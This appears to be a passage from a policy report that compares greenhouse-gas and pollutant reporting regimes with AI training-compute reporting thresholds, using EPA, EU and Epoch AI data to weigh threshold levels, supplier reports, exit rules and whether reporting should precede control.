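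The maximum number of runs depends on the chips, which operators don't have to identify. If newer chips did three times as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the same run would take 29 GWh, and the 500 GWh site could have completed 17 runs. If the site held ordinary web servers, it could have completed none. The regulation includes a measure of server capacity, but according to the European Commission study, it may have failed to capture the performance of servers built around graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI. A count of AI chips by model would narrow the estimate far more than more accurate energy metering would.

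Even a perfect chip count would not show what the chips were doing, because the same hardware can train a model, answer users' questions or run a climate simulation. Large training runs tend to keep chips busy day and night, while demand from users rises and falls, so hourly power readings might help to distinguish the two, but an annual total can't show this pattern. Reported data traffic is only weak evidence, because a chatbot can serve many users while sending little data compared with a video service.

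The public totals are even less informative. The largest size class in the EU database starts at 10 MW. A 10 MW centre running at full load all year would use 88 GWh, almost exactly the energy for the 10^26 run above. The class, which held 55 centres in the first round, groups sites that could barely complete one such run a year with any that could complete dozens.

Energy reports also arrive too late to serve as a warning. The energy used to train a model in January 2027 would be included in a report due in May 2028, whereas BIS's proposed quarterly notices would have described the training run before it began. A run split between several sites would be even harder to notice, especially if the sites had different operators.

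The reports also do not name customers. If an AI developer rented an entire colocation centre, the entry would list the centre's owner and operator but not the developer.

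## Where the emissions and compute cases agree and differ

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) uses emissions trading as a model for compute permits, which would be a control requirement rather than a reporting one. It also warns against pushing the analogy too far, because "Compute is not harm". The parallels with reporting-only thresholds are this report's own inference from the cases.

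| | US greenhouse gases (GHGRP) | European pollutant registers | US reports on AI training (BIS) | EU data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is measured | Tonnes CO2e a year at a facility | Amount of each pollutant a year at a facility | Operations used in training; speed of a cluster | Installed IT power |
| Threshold | 25,000 tonnes for most sources | One per pollutant, such as 100,000 tonnes of CO2, plus a capacity test | 10^26 operations; 10^20 operations a second | 500 kW |
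| Number of reporters | About 8,200 | 11,417 in 2004 | Zero to 15 companies (BIS estimate) | 770 in the first round |
| Coverage | About 85% of national emissions, counting suppliers (2009 estimate) | 96% of CO2 from listed activities, 48% of national CO2 (2004) | Unknown | Roughly a fifth of EU data centres' electricity |
| Who sees the data | The public, by facility | The public, by facility | The government only | Authorities by centre, the public in totals and averages |
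| Legal basis | Clean Air Act, section 114 | EU regulation that implements a UN protocol | Executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act | EU directive and Commission regulation |
| Later use | Refrigerant allowances, tax credits, a postponed methane charge, background to standards | Damage estimates, background to permit rules, changes to the register | None known for the reports; an export rule reused the threshold | Efficiency labels, background to minimum standards |
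| Present status | In force, with repeal proposed | In force, expanding from 2027 | Ended in January 2025 | In force |

### EPA's method applied to training compute

EPA chose the 25,000-tonne threshold by comparing how many facilities would have to report under each possible threshold with the share of emissions their reports would cover. In 2009, it expected about 10,000 facilities to report and, counting suppliers, their reports to cover about 85% of national emissions.

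A similar comparison is possible for training compute, using a table of notable AI models from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. A model counts as notable if, for example, it was state of the art, widely cited or very expensive to train. About 140 of the models published from January 2023 to August 2025 have a compute estimate. Training them took about 1.74 × 10^27 operations in total, and the shares below are fractions of that total.

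| Threshold (operations) | Models at or above it | Developers | Share of known training compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | 3 | 2 | 61% |
| 10^25 | 22 | 12 | 89% |
| 10^24 | 72 | 27 | 99.4% |
| 10^23 | 93 | 33 | 99.9% |

In these counts, a joint model belongs to the first organisation listed, and Google's laboratories are one developer. Some of the 72 models are further-trained versions of others in the table, so there were somewhat fewer separate large training runs.

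Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds ten developers and 28 percentage points of coverage. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds 15 more developers but only about 11 points, and the last step adds almost nothing. By EPA's reasoning, 10^25 looks better than 10^26, since a regulator could easily handle reports from 12 companies. The EU uses 10^25, although it attaches other duties to that threshold.

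I would not put much weight on that result, because the figure for the total is unreliable and a share of computing doesn't measure a share of risk.

### What the total leaves out

More than 100 notable models from the same period have no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The table has 12 models at or above 10^25 for 2024 but only six for the first eight months of 2025. Epoch AI notes that leading developers have published fewer details of their training, which probably explains the lower count better than a decline in large training runs. Four xAI models make up about half of the known total, which may mostly reflect how little is known about xAI's competitors.

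The gap is wider for 2026. In a July 2026 summary, Epoch AI still lists xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It also says that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026. Closed models released since Grok 4 either used less compute or had no public estimate above Grok 4's.

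Both explanations are plausible. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using a lot of compute for experiments on more efficient training before committing to a very large run. Outsiders can't tell how far this explains the absence of very large models. The 61% figure therefore describes the known models up to August 2025 and may be badly wrong for the models companies are training now.

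In 2009 EPA could use the national inventory to estimate coverage before any plant reported. Nobody has an equivalent inventory of training compute.

The individual estimates are also rough. Where a developer gives no details, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the table used above gives 2.1 × 10^26 operations, while a separate list from Epoch AI gives 6.4 × 10^25. With the lower figure, xAI would be the only developer above 10^26, and coverage at that threshold would fall to 53%.

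The separate list contains 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. The 33 come from the same 12 developers as the table's 22 models, so the number of companies at 10^25 is more reliable than the number of models or the share of compute.

### How many models will cross each line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip performance and the length of runs. It then estimates how the other notable models are distributed below that maximum, based on the pattern since 2010, and counts how many exceed each threshold. If trends continue, the number of models above 10^26 rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 80 two years later and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

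*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives 90% intervals of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP and 103 to 306 above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The two forecasts use overlapping data, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it might seem. Neither could have accounted for the largest known run staying the same size for a year.

The number of compute reports could still grow a lot, judging by what happened at lower thresholds. Epoch AI counted two models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. By May 2025 there were at least 324. A regulator who had chosen 10^23 in 2020 to follow a couple of unusual projects would have been reading hundreds of reports five years later. By contrast, EPA has kept its 25,000-tonne threshold since 2009, and the number of reporters is now somewhat below what it expected that year.

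The number of reporting companies may grow more slowly than the number of models. The 22 models above 10^25 came from 12 developers, and each company could cover all its runs in one report. Still, a fixed threshold of 10^26 could plausibly apply to dozens of developers by 2030.

### A training run is not a year of emissions

A factory that emitted 60,000 tonnes last year will probably emit a similar amount this year, so a late report on last year's emissions is still useful. But a large training run lasts only around 100 days, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the developer may release the model soon afterwards. An annual report on the run would come too late to serve as a warning, as would the data centres' energy reports.

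A compute rule therefore needs a notice before training, which the GHGRP never had to require. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists as advantages of compute that developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterwards. But a notice gives only the planned compute, which may change. A regulator would need a second report with the actual figure, and some way to check it, before it could treat the data like a plant's measured emissions.

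The contrast is smaller for companies than for models. Most large developers train one model after another, so a company's earlier reports would help officials judge its next plan. But these reports would be a weaker guide than a power station's past emissions, because the next model might use five times as much compute and have capabilities the last one lacked.

### Adding up tonnes and adding up operations

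Because every tonne of CO2e counts equally, reporters that account for 85% of national emissions also account for 85% of the country's contribution to warming. Risk may not add up with compute in the same way. Ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train used as much compute as one that took 10^26, but they may not pose the same combined risk. The larger model might have a dangerous capability that the others lack, or a small model trained on certain data might be the most dangerous of all.

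The 61% and 89% in the table above measure how much computing a regulator would learn about, but they give little indication of how much danger it would learn about. This is the most serious limit on applying EPA's method to compute, and better data would not remove it.

Compute is only loosely related to ability, even among the largest models. According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not judge it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute each time someone uses it. Two companies could therefore report the same training compute even if one uses a hundred times as much compute as the other to answer each question.

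Training methods also improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, which compounds to a factor of 6 to 150 over three years. Matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would then take between 1.7 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^23 operations. An EU-style threshold of 10^25 would still include the new model at the slow end of that range, but at the fast end even a threshold of 10^24 would miss it.

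*Training Compute Thresholds* predicts that this weakening will be gradual. A first filter that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for reporting, provided officials do not treat the absence of reports from below the threshold as evidence of safety.

### A handful of reporters

EPA receives thousands of reports, so it needs standard forms, software and automatic checks, and no single plant has much effect on the national total. An agency with a dozen AI developers could read every answer and ask follow-up questions, but one missing or false report would distort its total far more. If xAI had failed to report, the total compute in the table would have been halved.

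Small numbers make confidentiality harder too. There were two known developers at 10^26 operations, so each could have subtracted its own figure from a published total to find the other's. An agency that wanted to protect company secrets could publish almost no statistics at that threshold, but it could publish them at 10^25, where there were 12 developers.

The benefits of publication would also differ. Factory managers seem to have cut emissions partly because they could compare their plants with competitors'. An AI developer that learned a competitor's training compute might respond by training a larger model. Publishing safety test results could have a better effect, but the emissions studies give no direct evidence for that.

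### Chip makers and cloud companies as suppliers

New York goes further than the GHGRP in collecting reports from fuel suppliers. According to Mondaq, companies that supply natural gas, liquid fuels or coal to users in the state must report no matter how little they supply.

Chip makers and cloud companies are the obvious equivalents of fuel suppliers, but they would be involved for a different reason. Fuel suppliers matter because the emissions of small fuel users add up. Small users of computing mostly don't matter to a rule about very large training runs, so supplier reports would instead be used to check large developers' reports and find any large developers that didn't report.

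Cloud companies are the better source because they bill customers for chip time, which gives a rough measure of computing. Suppose a developer splits a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations equally between two cloud companies. If each company has to report only customers who could have reached 10^26, neither reports. With a supplier threshold of 10^25, or about 7 million hours on H100 chips, both report, and the agency can add the figures together if it can tell that the customer is the same. That much chip time costs about $14 million at $2 an hour, so the rule would not affect ordinary customers.

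A cloud company may not know what its customer did with the chips, so it would report the maximum computation the chips could have done. Emissions from fuel are simpler to estimate, because each litre of diesel can be burned only once and releases about 2.7 kilograms of CO2 regardless of who burns it.

Chip sales are harder to interpret because a chip works for years and owners can resell it. About 8,000 H100s running for a year could complete a run of 10^26 operations, so an agency could ask chip makers to name every customer whose purchases add up to that many. It would then need to keep a running balance:

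chips held = chips held before + purchases − resales − chips retired

Without reports of resales, the balance would become less accurate over time. Sales figures would still provide something close to the missing inventory, an upper limit on the computing available to each large buyer. They would also cover developers that own their machines and never appear in a cloud company's reports. Google is an awkward case because it is both supplier and user, training its models on AI chips it designs itself.

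### Methods and exit rules

EPA's requirement that everyone use common equations applies almost unchanged to compute reporting. Epoch AI's two estimates for GPT-4.5 show how easily one careful organisation can produce figures on both sides of a threshold. Developers have the records that Epoch AI lacks, but they would still need rules on whether to count later training stages, failed runs, and the compute used to generate training data with another model. If a state and the federal government chose different rules, the same training run could have two official compute totals. Many US states have avoided this problem with greenhouse gases by adopting EPA's methods.

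Exit rules need more adaptation for compute reporting. A plant can leave the GHGRP by cutting its emissions, but a finished model's training compute never falls, so a model above a fixed threshold stays above it long after that much compute has stopped being unusual.

One answer is to move the threshold with the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If someone then trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26, and the rule would no longer cover a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4.5.

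Whether a threshold should move with the largest training run depends on why the government wants the reports. If it wants early warning of abilities no model has had before, it can reasonably ignore models well behind the largest. If it worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it has reason to keep requiring reports on smaller models, because one that could help last year can still help now. A moving threshold would also make a company's duty to report depend on the size of a competitor's run, which might be secret. The agency could avoid this problem by announcing a new fixed number each year.

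### A purpose written into the law

The dispute over section 114 is about whether the GHGRP serves a purpose that the Clean Air Act recognises. A statute on compute reporting could settle that question in advance by authorising officials to use the reports to decide whether to regulate at all. It could also list the other agencies that may use them. If Congress had put such a provision in the Clean Air Act, EPA would have found it much harder to argue that data without a matching standard had no purpose.

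A stated purpose would not protect the reports from Congress, which postponed the methane charge less than three years after creating it. Stating a purpose might also make companies more nervous, because the law would openly mention regulation. But companies already have reason to expect regulation, since the government soon reused BIS's threshold in an export rule.

### Whether reporting should come first

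The best argument for starting with reports is that nobody yet knows where to set a limit on AI training. A permit requirement at 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4 and might have missed smaller models of similar ability. The same mistake in a reporting rule would have done much less harm. Several years of reports, combined with test results, would show how well compute predicts dangerous abilities and whether a limit should use some other measure.

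Figures that companies report before anything depends on them are also easier to trust, as the refrigerant allowances showed. AI reporting has already lost some of that advantage and will lose more as more laws base duties on the same figures.

The opposing argument is mainly about time. EPA collected annual data for about fifteen years without writing greenhouse gas standards for most of the industries that reported. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would become 125 times larger in three years. If a model capable of serious harm appeared in that period, the government would have a record of the training run but possibly no power to act on the model. A reporting law can also reduce the pressure on legislators to pass anything stronger, since they can say they have acted.

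People who fear unnecessary controls also have a good argument. The methane charge jumped suddenly at 25,000 tonnes because it reused a number that officials had picked to keep paperwork manageable. A compute threshold picked for the same reason could be used to determine who may train or export a model, simply because it was already in the law.

Legislators can meet the objection about reuse by requiring a new analysis before any agency attaches a control to a reporting threshold, or by setting separate thresholds for reporting and control from the start, as California and Washington did for carbon. The objection about delay is harder to meet because better reports would not resolve it. It is strongest where a single model could do severe and irreversible harm, and where the agency that receives a notice has no power to act on it. BIS would have had no such power under its 2024 proposal.
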